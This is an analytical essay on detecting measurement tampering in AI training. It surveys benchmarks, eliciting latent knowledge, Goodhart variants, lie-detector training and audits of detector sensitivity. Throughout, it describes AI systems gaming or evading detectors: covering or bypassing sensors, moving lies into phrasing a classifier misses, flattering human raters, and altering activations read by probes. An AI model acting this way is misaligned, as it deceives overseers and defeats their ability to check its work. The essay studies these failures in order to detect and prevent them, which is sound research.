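Each of their datasets has a *trusted* set, simple enough that people can be sure the measurements match the truth, and a harder *untrusted* set. In some untrusted examples, every measurement is positive. These are *real positives* if the outcome is good and *fake positives* if it is bad. A detection method is given the texts and the measurements, but not the truth for the untrusted examples. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

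- *Diamond in a vault* consists of short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a list that contains a diamond. Three measurements test the list's shine, its hardness and whether its printed form contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, a hard rock passes the hardness test, and the protector's code has overwritten the other two tests.
- *Generated stories* are plans by fictional AIs that have to reach a profit target. GPT-4 predicts what an auditor would find from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions. It also supplies the "truth" about whether the money is there.
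- *Text properties* is an artificial task in which a list of conditions determines how to edit a text. The method has to work out whether the last condition holds, when other edits can imitate its effects.
- *Function correctness* asks whether a program is right, with unit tests as the measurements. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

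In the first dataset, the code can alter the tests. In the last, a wrong function passes only because the tests are weak, which is gaming in the sense used so far. Both count as fake positives in the benchmark, as they would on the tracking view.

The most successful method was *probing for evidence of tampering*. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe on its activations to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with conflicting measurements, and hoped that the probe would also flag tampering that left no conflict. The accompanying post, also called *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, explains the idea with two cameras watching a diamond. If an AI hacks only one camera, the footage conflicts, whereas an honest failure to protect the diamond shows up on both.

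On the diamonds, four methods beat the simple baselines. On the stories, probing did best but scored well below a probe trained on the true labels, and one baseline scored below 0.5, so it tended to rank fakes above real positives. Probing also helped on the text properties, but no method beat the baselines on function correctness. Roger and colleagues note that neither of the last two datasets contains failed attempts that leave strong evidence of tampering, though they aren't sure whether this explains the poor results.

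Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, used the first two datasets to test a method that ignores the untrusted measurements. They trained two classifiers to agree on the trusted examples but to disagree confidently on the untrusted ones where they already differed most, so that one might learn the truth and the other the measurements. The method came within one percentage point of probing on the diamonds, but probing remained the best method on both datasets. In their runs, probing scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 in the original paper. They suspect that small differences in training explain the gap and caution against direct comparisons.

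*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* treats tampering detection as one case of the wider problem of training strong models on labels from weaker ones, and argues that this case is more likely to succeed than the general one. None of these scores shows how a detection method would perform as a training penalty, because the researchers created the tampering themselves in fixed datasets and no policy was learning to evade the methods.

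The diamond benchmark also leaves out a case where the tracking view and the intended-range definition disagree. In half of the generated data, the diamond is safe, but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. This is like a controller that seals pipe A and disables the sensor. There is no illusion, because the good result is real, but the detector no longer responds properly. Roger and colleagues excluded these examples from the test set because detecting either the diamond or the tampering would be enough to remove the incentive to tamper.

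### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem that inspired the diamond dataset. An AI controls the SmartVault, a building full of machinery that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show if a proposed plan is carried out. The AI then searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, yet produce video that looks just as good.

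More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them. They observe that the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards. So they want to train a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

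The obvious way to train a reporter is on simple cases where people know the answer, but two very different reporters would succeed on them. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the plan and the predicted video.

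If people label every training case correctly, both reporters have the same training loss, and nobody knows which one training would find. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

Suppose a model at the plant predicts the meter reading for each plan the controller considers. While the sensor is uncovered and pipe B is dry, both reporters give the right figure for the leak. Under Cover, the direct translator reports 10 litres and the human simulator reports 2, which is what an operator would infer from the meter. Reroute is harder because pipe B doesn't affect the reading. The model can therefore predict the reading perfectly without representing where the diverted water goes, and even a direct translator can report only what the model represents.

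Researchers have looked for training rules that favour the direct translator. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could vary its answers without being any more truthful, by using that state as a random seed to choose among the possible worlds that fit the video.

Experiments on language models are more encouraging than these worst-case arguments. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models that answer truthfully when the prompt mentions Alice but make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. Probes trained on the Alice prompts still tracked the truth on the Bob prompts, where the models' answers did not. Even probes trained only on easy examples recovered much of the truth on hard ones. The test was favourable to the probes, since training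 did not reward the models for hiding the truth from them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using latent knowledge during training instead of extracting it afterwards. Developers condition the model on evaluators of varying quality, and in deployment they ask for behaviour that an ideal evaluator would approve. This relies on the model generalising beyond every evaluator it has encountered.

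### Causal Goodhart

Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In *regressional* Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the best scores also selects for lucky errors. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection leads into conditions where the old relation doesn't hold. For example, a wind gauge may understate wind speeds above its design limits.

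In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention changes the relation between the goal and the metric. Somebody might intervene on the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades, on a variable between the goal and the metric, or on a cause they share. For example, if a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, scores on two tests may become less correlated because differences in those skills no longer contribute to both. The relation can change even if everybody understood the original one perfectly.

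Manheim and Garrabrant treat incentives for other people as a separate, *adversarial* case. According to a story from colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras. In the model of this case, the agent finds a cause of the metric that used to be constant and changes it. The sensor's sensitivity is such a cause, because it stayed at 1 until the controller had a reason to cover the sensor. Reroute instead changes a cause of the harm that used to be constant, the leak from pipe B. The plant's old records would give no warning of either policy, because the reading equalled the harm on every day they cover.

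The operator can't tell what caused a discrepancy just by measuring it. Suppose the meter reads 4 litres when 7 have escaped. The controller may have partly covered the sensor, silt from a flood may have settled on it, or the cause could be noise. For example, suppose the operator tries many policies whose true leaks are normally distributed around 10 litres with a standard deviation of 2, and the sensor's errors have the same standard deviation. Policies that read 4 will then leak 7 litres on average, even though nothing has interfered with the sensor.

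*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar ambiguity in reward models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length can correlate with quality without causing it. A reward model that learns to reward length will then select longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, this causal failure should look much like the regressional kind in its experiments.

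Correlation alone can also mislead in both directions. If the leak varies from day to day and the controller always covers the sensor, the reading is always a fifth of the harm, so the correlation is perfect even though the meter misses 80% of the water. In a second case, the controller repairs pipe A so well that it leaks exactly 2 litres every day, while pipe B drips a random amount of up to a litre. The reading then varies only because of small sensor errors, so its correlation with the harm is zero even though the repair succeeded. An operator who judges by tracking should therefore compare the amounts as well as the correlation.

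The causal diagnosis helps her decide what to fix. A second sensor on pipe B would remove the incentive for Reroute but not for Cover. A guard that keeps the controller from covering the sensor would prevent Cover but not Reroute. Cleaning removes silt, and repeated measurements reduce the effect of random errors. She can rightly condemn the results of both Cover and Reroute under the tracking view, but it doesn't identify any of these remedies.

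I think measuring the harm, if practical, is the better way to start finding out whether there is a problem at all. This requires true labels for at least a sample of what the trained policy does, and an overseer of the SmartVault may have no way to get them. The labels also apply only to the policy that produced them, so the operator has to collect the water again after retraining the controller. With a correct causal diagram, she could predict that any policy that diverts water into pipe B will lower the reading without reducing the harm, even if no controller has tried it yet. But if she had drawn the diagram without knowing about pipe B, she could not have used it to predict Reroute, whereas she would have discovered Reroute by measuring all the escaping water.

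## Where the views part: what counts as harm and what as detector

Two inspectors who both know exactly where the water goes can reach opposite verdicts on Reroute if one describes the plant with a single variable for the total leak and the other uses a variable for each pipe. Much of the disagreement between the four views comes from choices like this.

### One leak or two

Suppose the first inspector writes M = k × H, where H is the total leak and k is the meter reading per litre leaked. At baseline k is 1. Under Reroute 10 litres escape and the meter reads 2, so k is 0.2. Cover gives the same figures. On the intended-range view, k has left its range of 0.9 to 1.1, so the controller has tampered. The controller also intends the lower k, since the baseline policy would score just as well if k were guaranteed to be 0.2. On the path view, the whole 8-litre fall in the meter reading runs through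 the detector.

With a variable for each pipe, all three verdicts reverse. The sensitivity s is still 1, the controller intends only to get water out of pipe A, and the whole fall runs through the leak. Only the tracking view gives the same verdict either way, because it compares the 10 litres that escaped with the 2 on the meter. That verdict still depends on what the designers count as harm. If pipe B empties into a tank and the plant reuses the water, the harm is 2 litres, which the meter reads correctly.

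Both inspectors have the equations right. Let q be the share of the escaping water that comes from pipe A. Then M = s × q × H, and k = s × q. Reroute lowers q from 1 to 0.2. The inspectors disagree about whether q is part of the harm or part of the detector, and the equations don't determine which.

The single-variable model does have a defect. We test the sensor by setting the harm and reading the meter, but setting the total leak to 10 litres doesn't determine the reading. The meter will read 10 if all the water comes from pipe A and 0 if it all comes from pipe B. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, describes the same problem with cholesterol, which has one component that causes heart disease and another that prevents it. In the paper's made-up figures, a "medium" total goes with a 10% chance of heart disease if the protective component is high and the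 harmful one low, and with an 80% chance if it is the other way round. A randomised trial of total cholesterol would produce a single figure and wouldn't show that the result depended on how the researchers had changed the total.

The inspector can remove the ambiguity by specifying how she produces the leak. Suppose the diversion carries off four fifths of the water leaving the hole in pipe A. If she enlarges the hole, the meter shows a fifth of the extra water, so 0.2 is now a proper measure of sensitivity, but she obtained it by treating the diversion as part of the detector.

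Dong (2022) points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that whether an intervention is well defined depends on which effect we care about. If every litre does the same damage to the cellar floor, the total leak has a well-defined effect on the floor but not a well-defined one on the meter. So the variable that best expresses what the designers want to reduce can be a bad one for testing their sensor.

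### A sensor that read too high

Suppose the sensor on pipe A has always read 4 litres too high, so that M = A + 4. With a leak of 10 litres, the reading is 14. The controller recalibrates the sensor and the reading falls to 10. The same amount of water escapes, so the entire fall comes through the detector path, as it does under Cover. But nothing is wrong in this case, because the recalibration has given the operator a more accurate meter.

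The path view doesn't distinguish correcting the meter from tampering with it. If the controller winds the meter back by 8 litres instead of 4, the method attributes 8 litres to the detector path, without showing that the first 4 removed an error and the next 4 introduced one. A path-specific penalty with the sensor held at its faulty baseline would also give no credit for recalibrating. This matters little, because every action's penalty is 4 points too high, so their ranking stays the same.

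The incentive view has a similar problem. A controller penalised for the reading has an incentive to lower the offset, and if it recalibrates for that reason, it intends the lower offset. An experimenter could learn more by giving the controller a sensor that reads 4 litres too low. A controller trained to keep the sensor accurate would correct this error too, but one trained only to lower the reading would leave it uncorrected.

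On the intended-range view, recalibration isn't tampering, because a reading of 14 for 10 litres was already outside the range of 9 to 11 and recalibration brings it back inside. This depends on the designers having based the range on what the meter should show. If they had based it on what the installed sensor did show, plus or minus 10%, the range would be 12.6 to 15.4, and recalibration would be tampering. On the tracking view, recalibration isn't tampering whatever the range, because the reading now matches the leak.

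### An answer that is both the harm and the evidence

When a language model lies to a user, its answer causes the harm and is also what a classifier reads to detect the harm. If the classifier's code and weights never change, it always gives the same reading for the same answer. If the classifier's "response" means how it responds to text, then no policy could alter that response, just as holding a picture up to a camera doesn't alter how the camera responds to light.

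A policy can still alter the classifier's response to lies. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of lies in plain language and 20% of lies in technical language, and never flags a true answer. Before training, the model lies in half its answers, always in plain language, and the classifier flags 45% of answers. After training, it lies in 40%, always in technical language, and the classifier flags 8%. The classifier is still as good at catching each kind of lie, but the overall share of lies caught has dropped from 90% to 20%, which looks like tampering. An inspector with a separate variable for each style would call this gaming, because the model has moved its lies to where the classifier was already weak. The case has the same structure as Reroute, with technical language in place of pipe B.

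The path view also has to split the answer into what it claims and how it is phrased. If the answer is a single node, it causes both the harm and the detector's reading, and no path to the reading runs through the harm. With separate nodes, we can change the claims first, which lowers the flagged share from 45% to 36%, and then the phrasing, which lowers it to 8%. We then attribute 9 points of the drop to the harm path and 28 to the detector path.

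Under Cundy and Gleave's payoffs, a lie has an expected reward of 2 − 3p, where p is the share of such lies the detector catches. A technical lie (p = 0.2) therefore earns 1.4, compared with 1 for the truth and −0.7 for a plain lie (p = 0.9), so the objective rewards the switch to technical language. A policy that adopted technical language because its users preferred it would lower the detector's reading just as much, but as a side effect.

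Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give the rule that different variables shouldn't stand for logically related events. Martha can't say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", so no intervention could make the first true and the second false. Similarly, an experimenter can stop an answer from being a lie only by changing the answer or the facts. In Cundy and Gleave's set-up, where a lie is an answer that the supplied context contradicts, she could rewrite the context so that the same answer became true. A classifier that takes only the answer as input would then give the same output as before, and would seem insensitive to lying. If she instead corrected the answer and kept its style, the same classifier might appear sensitive. A claim about the detector's sensitivity to lying therefore means little unless she specifies how she would change the answer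 or the context.

### When the detector reads activations

When the detector is a probe on the model's own activations, the network that produces the harm is also part of the detector. Training changes that network, so the probe can give a different reading on an identical lie afterward. An experimenter can check for this by running a fixed set of lies through the model before and after training. If the probe flags 90% of them before and 30% after, a shift to another kind of lie can't explain the drop, because the lies are the same. On the intended-range view, the drop is tampering if 30% is below the range the designers accepted.

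Applying the incentive view then requires specifying what counts as the model's decision. In a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues argue that the network's internals are the decision, because retraining with different feedback would change the internals but not how they produce behaviour. On that labelling, a model whose feedback depends on an interpretation of its internals has an incentive to obscure them. If the diagram marked only the behaviour as a decision, no decision would affect the interpretation, and the incentive would disappear. Ward and colleagues say explicitly that their answer is relative to the set of variables.

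An agent's own need for information may limit this kind of tampering. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent that relies on the same observations as its reward function has a reason to keep them informative. A model that has to keep track of the truth to lie convincingly may have a similar reason to preserve it, though it could store the truth in a form that the probe can't read.

A detector can also get worse without any incentive to evade it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares a model trained on a reward that matched the task with one trained on a reward that favoured something else. Both rewards depended on the question and the final output, not on the model's written reasoning. The mismatched reward made it harder for a monitor, itself a language model, to judge from that reasoning whether the model was pursuing the intended task.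 On the intended-range view, a large enough loss of this kind counts against the policy. On the incentive view it does not, because the monitor's verdict was not part of either reward.

### Persuading a human rater

Suppose a rater marks an answer as wrong, the model defends it, and the rater changes the mark. The model may have given sound reasons or flattered the rater. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that the rater is on the causal path from the system's behaviour to its feedback, so the system has an incentive to influence the rater. The incentive applies to both sound reasons and flattery, and on the path view both act through the detector. A helper system that warns raters about manipulation makes manipulation harder, but the incentive remains, and the model gains a reason to deceive the helper as well.

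*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by process. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, whereas manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. We can turn part of this distinction into a test of sensitivity by having the model defend a wrong answer. A rater moved only by sound reasons should keep the low mark, because the model has none to give. Flattery can work just as well for a wrong answer as for a right one, so it makes the mark depend less on whether the answer is right. A designer who wants that dependence can therefore call flattery tampering, while treating sound reasons as more like the recalibration.

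Ward, Everitt and colleagues also discuss a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence. A reader of the post objected that "covert" is subjective, since anything can appeal to the biases of the wrong person. The objection also applies to the intended range, because somebody has to decide what may properly influence a rater, and a confident tone or a well-chosen example would be hard to classify.

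Raters may be bad at making the distinction. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust an always-right model 67% of the time and an always-wrong model 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%. Flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion, although that doesn't show that flattery caused it. The participants were not raters in a training run, but the results suggest that changing someone's mind is weak evidence of having given them good reasons.

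*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) notes that "persuasion" covers both open reasoning and covert exploitation, and that some evaluations score only the listener's reported belief. Like total cholesterol, which combines LDL and HDL, a count of changed minds combines two kinds of influence with different effects on the rater's accuracy.

On the tracking view, a model passes if its raters' marks match the correct answers. A model that flatters its raters will therefore pass when it happens to be right, even though the same raters may miss its next mistake.

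### The verdicts side by side

| Case | Intended range | Incentive or intention | Causal path | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute, one variable for the total leak | Tampering | Intends lower sensitivity | All through the detector | Fails |
| Reroute, one variable per pipe | Gaming | Intends less water from pipe A | All through the leak | Fails |
| Sensor that read too high, corrected | No tampering | Intends a lower offset | All through the detector | Passes |
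| Lies moved into technical language | Tampering, or gaming if each style has a variable | Objective rewards the change of style | 28 of 37 points through the detector | Fails |
| Same lies, changed activations | Tampering if outside the range | Incentive if the internals are the decision | Through the detector | Fails if lies go unflagged |
| Rater persuaded by sound reasons | No tampering | Intends a better mark | Through the rater | Passes |
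| Rater persuaded by flattery | Tampering | Intends a better mark | Through the rater | Fails if the answer is wrong |

The incentive and path columns have the same entries for sound reasons as for flattery, and for recalibrating a sensor as for covering it. Both views describe how a policy influenced the reading, but neither includes a standard for what the reading should have been. The other two views include such a standard, either a tolerance or the true amount of harm.

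### Whether the choice of variables is arbitrary

Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish between a model's equations and its variables. Once somebody has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and experiments can check them. The choice of variables is partly subjective. An engineer may blame a traffic accident on the design of the road, and a psychologist may blame it on the driver's recent break-up, and both answers are reasonable. The dispute over Reroute can be harmless in the same way. If both inspectors know about pipe B, they expect the same 10 litres on the floor and 2 on the meter, and both would put a second sensor on pipe B.

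The choice of variables matters more if something depends on the verdict. Suppose the developers have promised to discard any policy that tampers. If they choose the variables after the run, they can keep Reroute or discard it as they please. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) warns that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse.

Some choices of variables are easier to defend than others. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. We can't tell whose rock broke the bottle from a model that includes only the two throws and the broken bottle. To decide between two possible causes, we need a variable whose value depends on which one was responsible. By that standard the model with only H, k and M is inadequate, since each of these variables has the same value under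 Cover as under Reroute.

Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest adding variables to see whether the verdict stops changing. Replacing the variable for the total leak with one for each pipe changes the verdict on Reroute from tampering to gaming. Dividing pipe A further into its joints, all covered by the same sensor, doesn't change the verdict again. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that new variables matter only when they add a new causal route, as pipe B does by giving the controller a way to cause harm that the sensor doesn't detect. They had no proof of this, and they were writing about the causes of particular events, not about tampering.

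These standards don't settle what to do with q. We can describe the plant by the leaks from A and B, or by the total and the share, and translate between the two descriptions whenever any water escapes. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends a result by Spirtes that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that no set is the correct one. He then asks how far the possibility of intervening or a preference for simplicity can help us choose. An engineer can work on either pipe alone, but she has to work on both to change the share while keeping the total fixed. That is a reason to prefer one variable per pipe, but not a reason to think that diverting the water is a more innocent way to fool the meter.

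Philosophers who define causes by the effects of interventions disagree about how much this relativity matters. James Woodward first defined causes relative to a set of variables, then dropped the restriction from his most general notion of a cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the restriction, arguing that causal concepts are meant to help people reason about how they could manipulate things. Dong likewise treats variable choice as a practical matter that depends on the aim of the study. Rice, in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, would justify the choice by the limits of the available measurements and modelling techniques. Choosing variables this way would be risky for detecting tampering, since diverting water to pipe B works only because nobody measures pipe B.

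### Fixing the variables before training

One answer is for the plant's designers to list the harm variables and the tolerance in advance, and to say whether the pipework belongs to the detector. Nobody could then adjust the variables to suit a policy they wanted to keep.

The drawback is that the list will be incomplete. A controller may find a third pipe, or a language model a style, that nobody thought to test, and the written test will pass it. If the designers amend the list afterwards, they give up some of the protection it was meant to provide. Halpern and Hitchcock's discussion of legal standards shows the same trade-off. A seat belt that falls short of the standard can count as a cause of a death, but if a belt that meets the standard breaks in an extreme crash, the circumstances count as the cause under the law. Manufacturers know what is required of them, but a passenger may still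 die when the belt meets the standard. For human raters, the designers would need a list of the considerations that may change a rater's mind, which seems hopeless except for narrow tasks.

### Letting purpose draw the line

The other answer is to accept that a detector has a purpose and to ask whether each change serves it. Halpern and Hitchcock give a reason to think equations alone could never be enough. An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The equations have the same form as those for a forest fire that either lightning or a match would have started. People readily call the lightning and the match causes of the fire, but most would not call the antidote a cause of the survival. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank situations by how normal they are, using norms that include how a mechanical part is supposed to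 work. The meter needs such a norm too, because correcting a meter that reads 4 litres too high is the same operation as taking 4 litres off an accurate one.

This handles recalibration and flattery sensibly, but it makes the verdict depend on the judge. Halpern and Hitchcock concede that a modeller who can freely choose what counts as normal can make any claim about actual causes come out false, and they cite an experiment in which people's views on abortion affected what they judged to have caused a miscarriage. Considered judgements about purpose are also too slow for training, which requires a number for each answer being scored. If the judge is a person who reads the model's explanations, the model may be able to flatter the judge too.

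Designers can combine the two by listing the variables and the range, adding a sentence about what the detector is for, and agreeing to follow that sentence on anything the list leaves out. For example, "The meter shows how much water the plant loses, from any pipe" would rule out Reroute even if the designers didn't know about pipe B. They would still have to decide whether water that ends up in a tank counts as lost.

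## Counterfactual tests for a training run

Once designers have defined harm and the detector's purpose, somebody has to check a training run against those definitions. At the plant this is easy, because the inspector can set the leak to 10 litres and read the meter. Nobody can set a language model's rate of lying this way, but developers can label some of its outputs, rewrite some, score them with another detector, or retrain the model under different conditions. Each of these methods replaces part of the inspector's test but requires an assumption that hers does not.

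Suppose developers train a model with a penalty for every output that a yes-or-no detector flags. The detector flags 36% of outputs before training and 6% after. The developers want to know what caused the 30-point drop.

### Auditing a random sample

The developers draw one random sample of outputs from the original model and another from the trained model, using the same pool of prompts. People who can't see the detector's verdicts then label each output as harmful or harmless. Suppose they find this:

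| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 40% | 30% |
| Share of harmful outputs the detector flags | 90% | 20% |
| Flagged outputs, as a share of all outputs | 36% | 6% |

If the detector never flags a harmless output, the last row is the product of the other two, just as the plant's reading is the leak times s. Reducing the harm alone would lower the flag rate from 36% to 27%, a fall of 9 points. Reducing the sensitivity alone would lower it to 8%, a fall of 28 points. These add up to 37 points, 7 more than the actual fall of 30, and that difference is the interaction. If we change the harm first, as the inspector does, the harm path accounts for 9 points of the fall and the detector path for 21. The penalty fell by five sixths, although the harm fell by only a quarter.

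Real detectors also raise false alarms. Let h be the share of harmful outputs, s the sensitivity and f the share of harmless outputs that the detector flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the classical relation between these and the flag rate F, which in this notation is

$$F = sh + f(1-h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{F-f}{s-f}.$$

If the original detector also flagged 5% of harmless outputs, these false alarms would add 3 percentage points to the flag rate. A model could remove those points by avoiding phrases that trigger false alarms, without changing the amount of harm or the detector's sensitivity.

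The second equation, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, lets developers measure s and f once, before training, and then calculate harm from the flag rate without further labelling, but only if the detector's error rates are the same for both models. Training against the detector creates an incentive to change those rates. In the example, developers using this method would divide 6% by 0.9 and report that harm had fallen to 6.7%, when the true figure is 30%.

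*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this mistake in comparisons between models. It summarises a judge's quality as J, which is the judge's sensitivity plus the share of negative cases it correctly passes, minus 1. Errors in the calibration grow by a factor of 1/J. In the example, J is 0.9 before training and 0.2 afterwards, so a slight overestimate of the false-alarm rate distorts the second estimate far more. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. In that subject, a comparison that used the same calibration for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. The remedy is to label outputs from each model, including the trained one.

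A small sample can reveal a collapse in the detector's sensitivity. With 100 labels per model, auditors would find that the detector flagged about 36 of 40 harmful outputs before training and 6 of 30 afterwards, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. The estimated fall in harm from the same labels would be 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of 13, so the developers couldn't be sure that harm had fallen. They would need about 400 labels per model to bring that margin below 7 points.

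More labels don't help if the labels get worse. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated Cundy and Gleave's experiment on larger models, using a language model to judge which answers were deceptive. One judging prompt asked for a simple yes or no. A stricter one also counted attempts to make the reader believe something that the context didn't support. On 200 answers from an untrained model, the judge found deception in 23.5% with the first prompt and 30.0% with the stricter one. On 200 answers from a policy trained with a lie detector, it found 57.5% and 74.0%. Training therefore raised measured deception by 34 points with the first prompt and 44 with the stricter one.

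A person then labelled the answers on which the prompts disagreed, without knowing which model had written them or what verdict each prompt had produced. The labeller agreed with the stricter prompt's verdict on 28 of the 33 disputed answers from the trained policy. That policy had learned to omit and play down bad news, and such answers often passed as honest under the simpler prompt. An audit can blind its labellers in a similar way by shuffling the outputs from before and after training into one batch, so that they can't apply a different standard to each model. This won't help if the trained model's harm is too subtle for the labellers to notice.

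### Comparing sensitivity within each type of harm

The 20% in the audit is only the share of harmful outputs that the detector happened to flag. The detector may have become worse at catching every kind of harm, or the model may have switched to a kind that the detector always missed. Suppose the harmful outputs were of two types:

| Type of harm | Share of outputs before | Share of outputs after | Share the detector flags |
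|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 3.75% | 90% |
| New | 0% | 26.25% | 10% |

After training, the detector flags 3.375% of outputs for the old harm and 2.625% for the new, or 6% in total. These totals match the audit, but the detector's sensitivity to each type of harm has not changed. Of the 30-point fall, 9 points now come from less harm and 21 from the change in the mix. As with Reroute, the remedy is to extend the detector to the new harm.

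The developers test whether the detector would still catch as large a share of harmful outputs if the model had kept its old mix of harms. They list the types of harm before looking at the detector's flags, sort the harmful outputs found in the audit into those types, and compare the detector's sensitivity before and after training within each type.

The original model produced no examples of the new harm, so the developers have no earlier detection rate for it. They can get one by running the original detector on the trained model's outputs. A text-only classifier can score these directly, but for a probe, the developers have to feed the text back through the original model and read the activations there. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) scores each output using the original model's activations and again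 using the trained model's, and calls the difference *representation drift*. If the probe misses an output in both models, the text is hard to catch, but if it misses the output only in the trained model, training has changed the network that the probe reads.

Hollinsworth and colleagues had measured undetected lies using the original model's activations, so they checked whether this had made their results look better than they were. They trained a new probe on the trained policy's activations and recalculated the rates. The new rates differed from the original ones by no more than the variation between runs.

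Their data also show that an average detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of deception. Most of the deceptive answers in one test set came from a model that had been told to deceive, and the detector caught these almost perfectly. A minority came from the same model without that instruction, and the detector flagged only 9% of these for a model with 8 billion parameters and 2% for one with 70 billion. If a model's lies shifted from the first kind to the second, the average would fall, and its developers might wrongly conclude that the model had disabled the detector.

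The spontaneous lies also came from an unusual selection of situations, which might explain the difference. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore compared each lie with a truthful answer to the same prompt. The chance that the lie got the higher score was 53% to 72% for spontaneous lies and at least 90% for instructed lies, compared with 50% for guessing. They don't conclude that the detector is broken, because many of the spontaneous lies were subtle and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did.

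Earlier experiments can suggest types for the list. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on flattering lies and on statements from a model told to play a dishonest person. A developer who uses a truth probe should give each of these two types its own row.

The test assumes that the detector's sensitivity is roughly uniform within each type. If the old type contains two subtypes, a shift toward the one the detector catches less often will look like a loss of sensitivity, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Splitting the types further leaves fewer examples of each. In a sample of 400 outputs from the trained model, only about 15 would show the old harm, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 75%. And if every distinct output were its own type, the test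 would be uninformative, because no fixed classifier could lose sensitivity within a type.

### Rewriting outputs

Harmful and harmless outputs usually also differ in length, topic and tone. Rewriting an output is the closest developers can get to changing the harm alone. They have another language model remove the harm from an output without changing anything else, then measure how far the detector's score drops. They can also keep the harm and change the form, for example by restating a technical lie in plain words. If the score rises sharply, the technical language was hiding the lie from the detector.

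The difficulty is that language models change more than they are asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a correction for this, which they developed to find out which attributes of an answer a reward model responds to. RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. It compares the rewrite with a second rewrite that puts the attribute back, and doesn't use the original's score at all. Let R be the detector's score, y a harmful output, and Re(y, 0) and Re(y, 1) its rewrites without and with the harm. The estimated effect of the harm is the average of

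$$R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)).$$

If the rewriter always tidies the grammar, then both texts have tidy grammar and the difference doesn't include it.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by measuring whether opening with a vowel changed a reward model's score, which it presumably shouldn't. They added typos only to the reviews that opened with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. The rewriter made it open with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that the opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When the rewriter restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives an effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate and a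 plain comparison of averages got steadily worse.

When applied to several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects for length than the plain comparison did, so some of these models' apparent preference for long answers may come from the data used to measure it.

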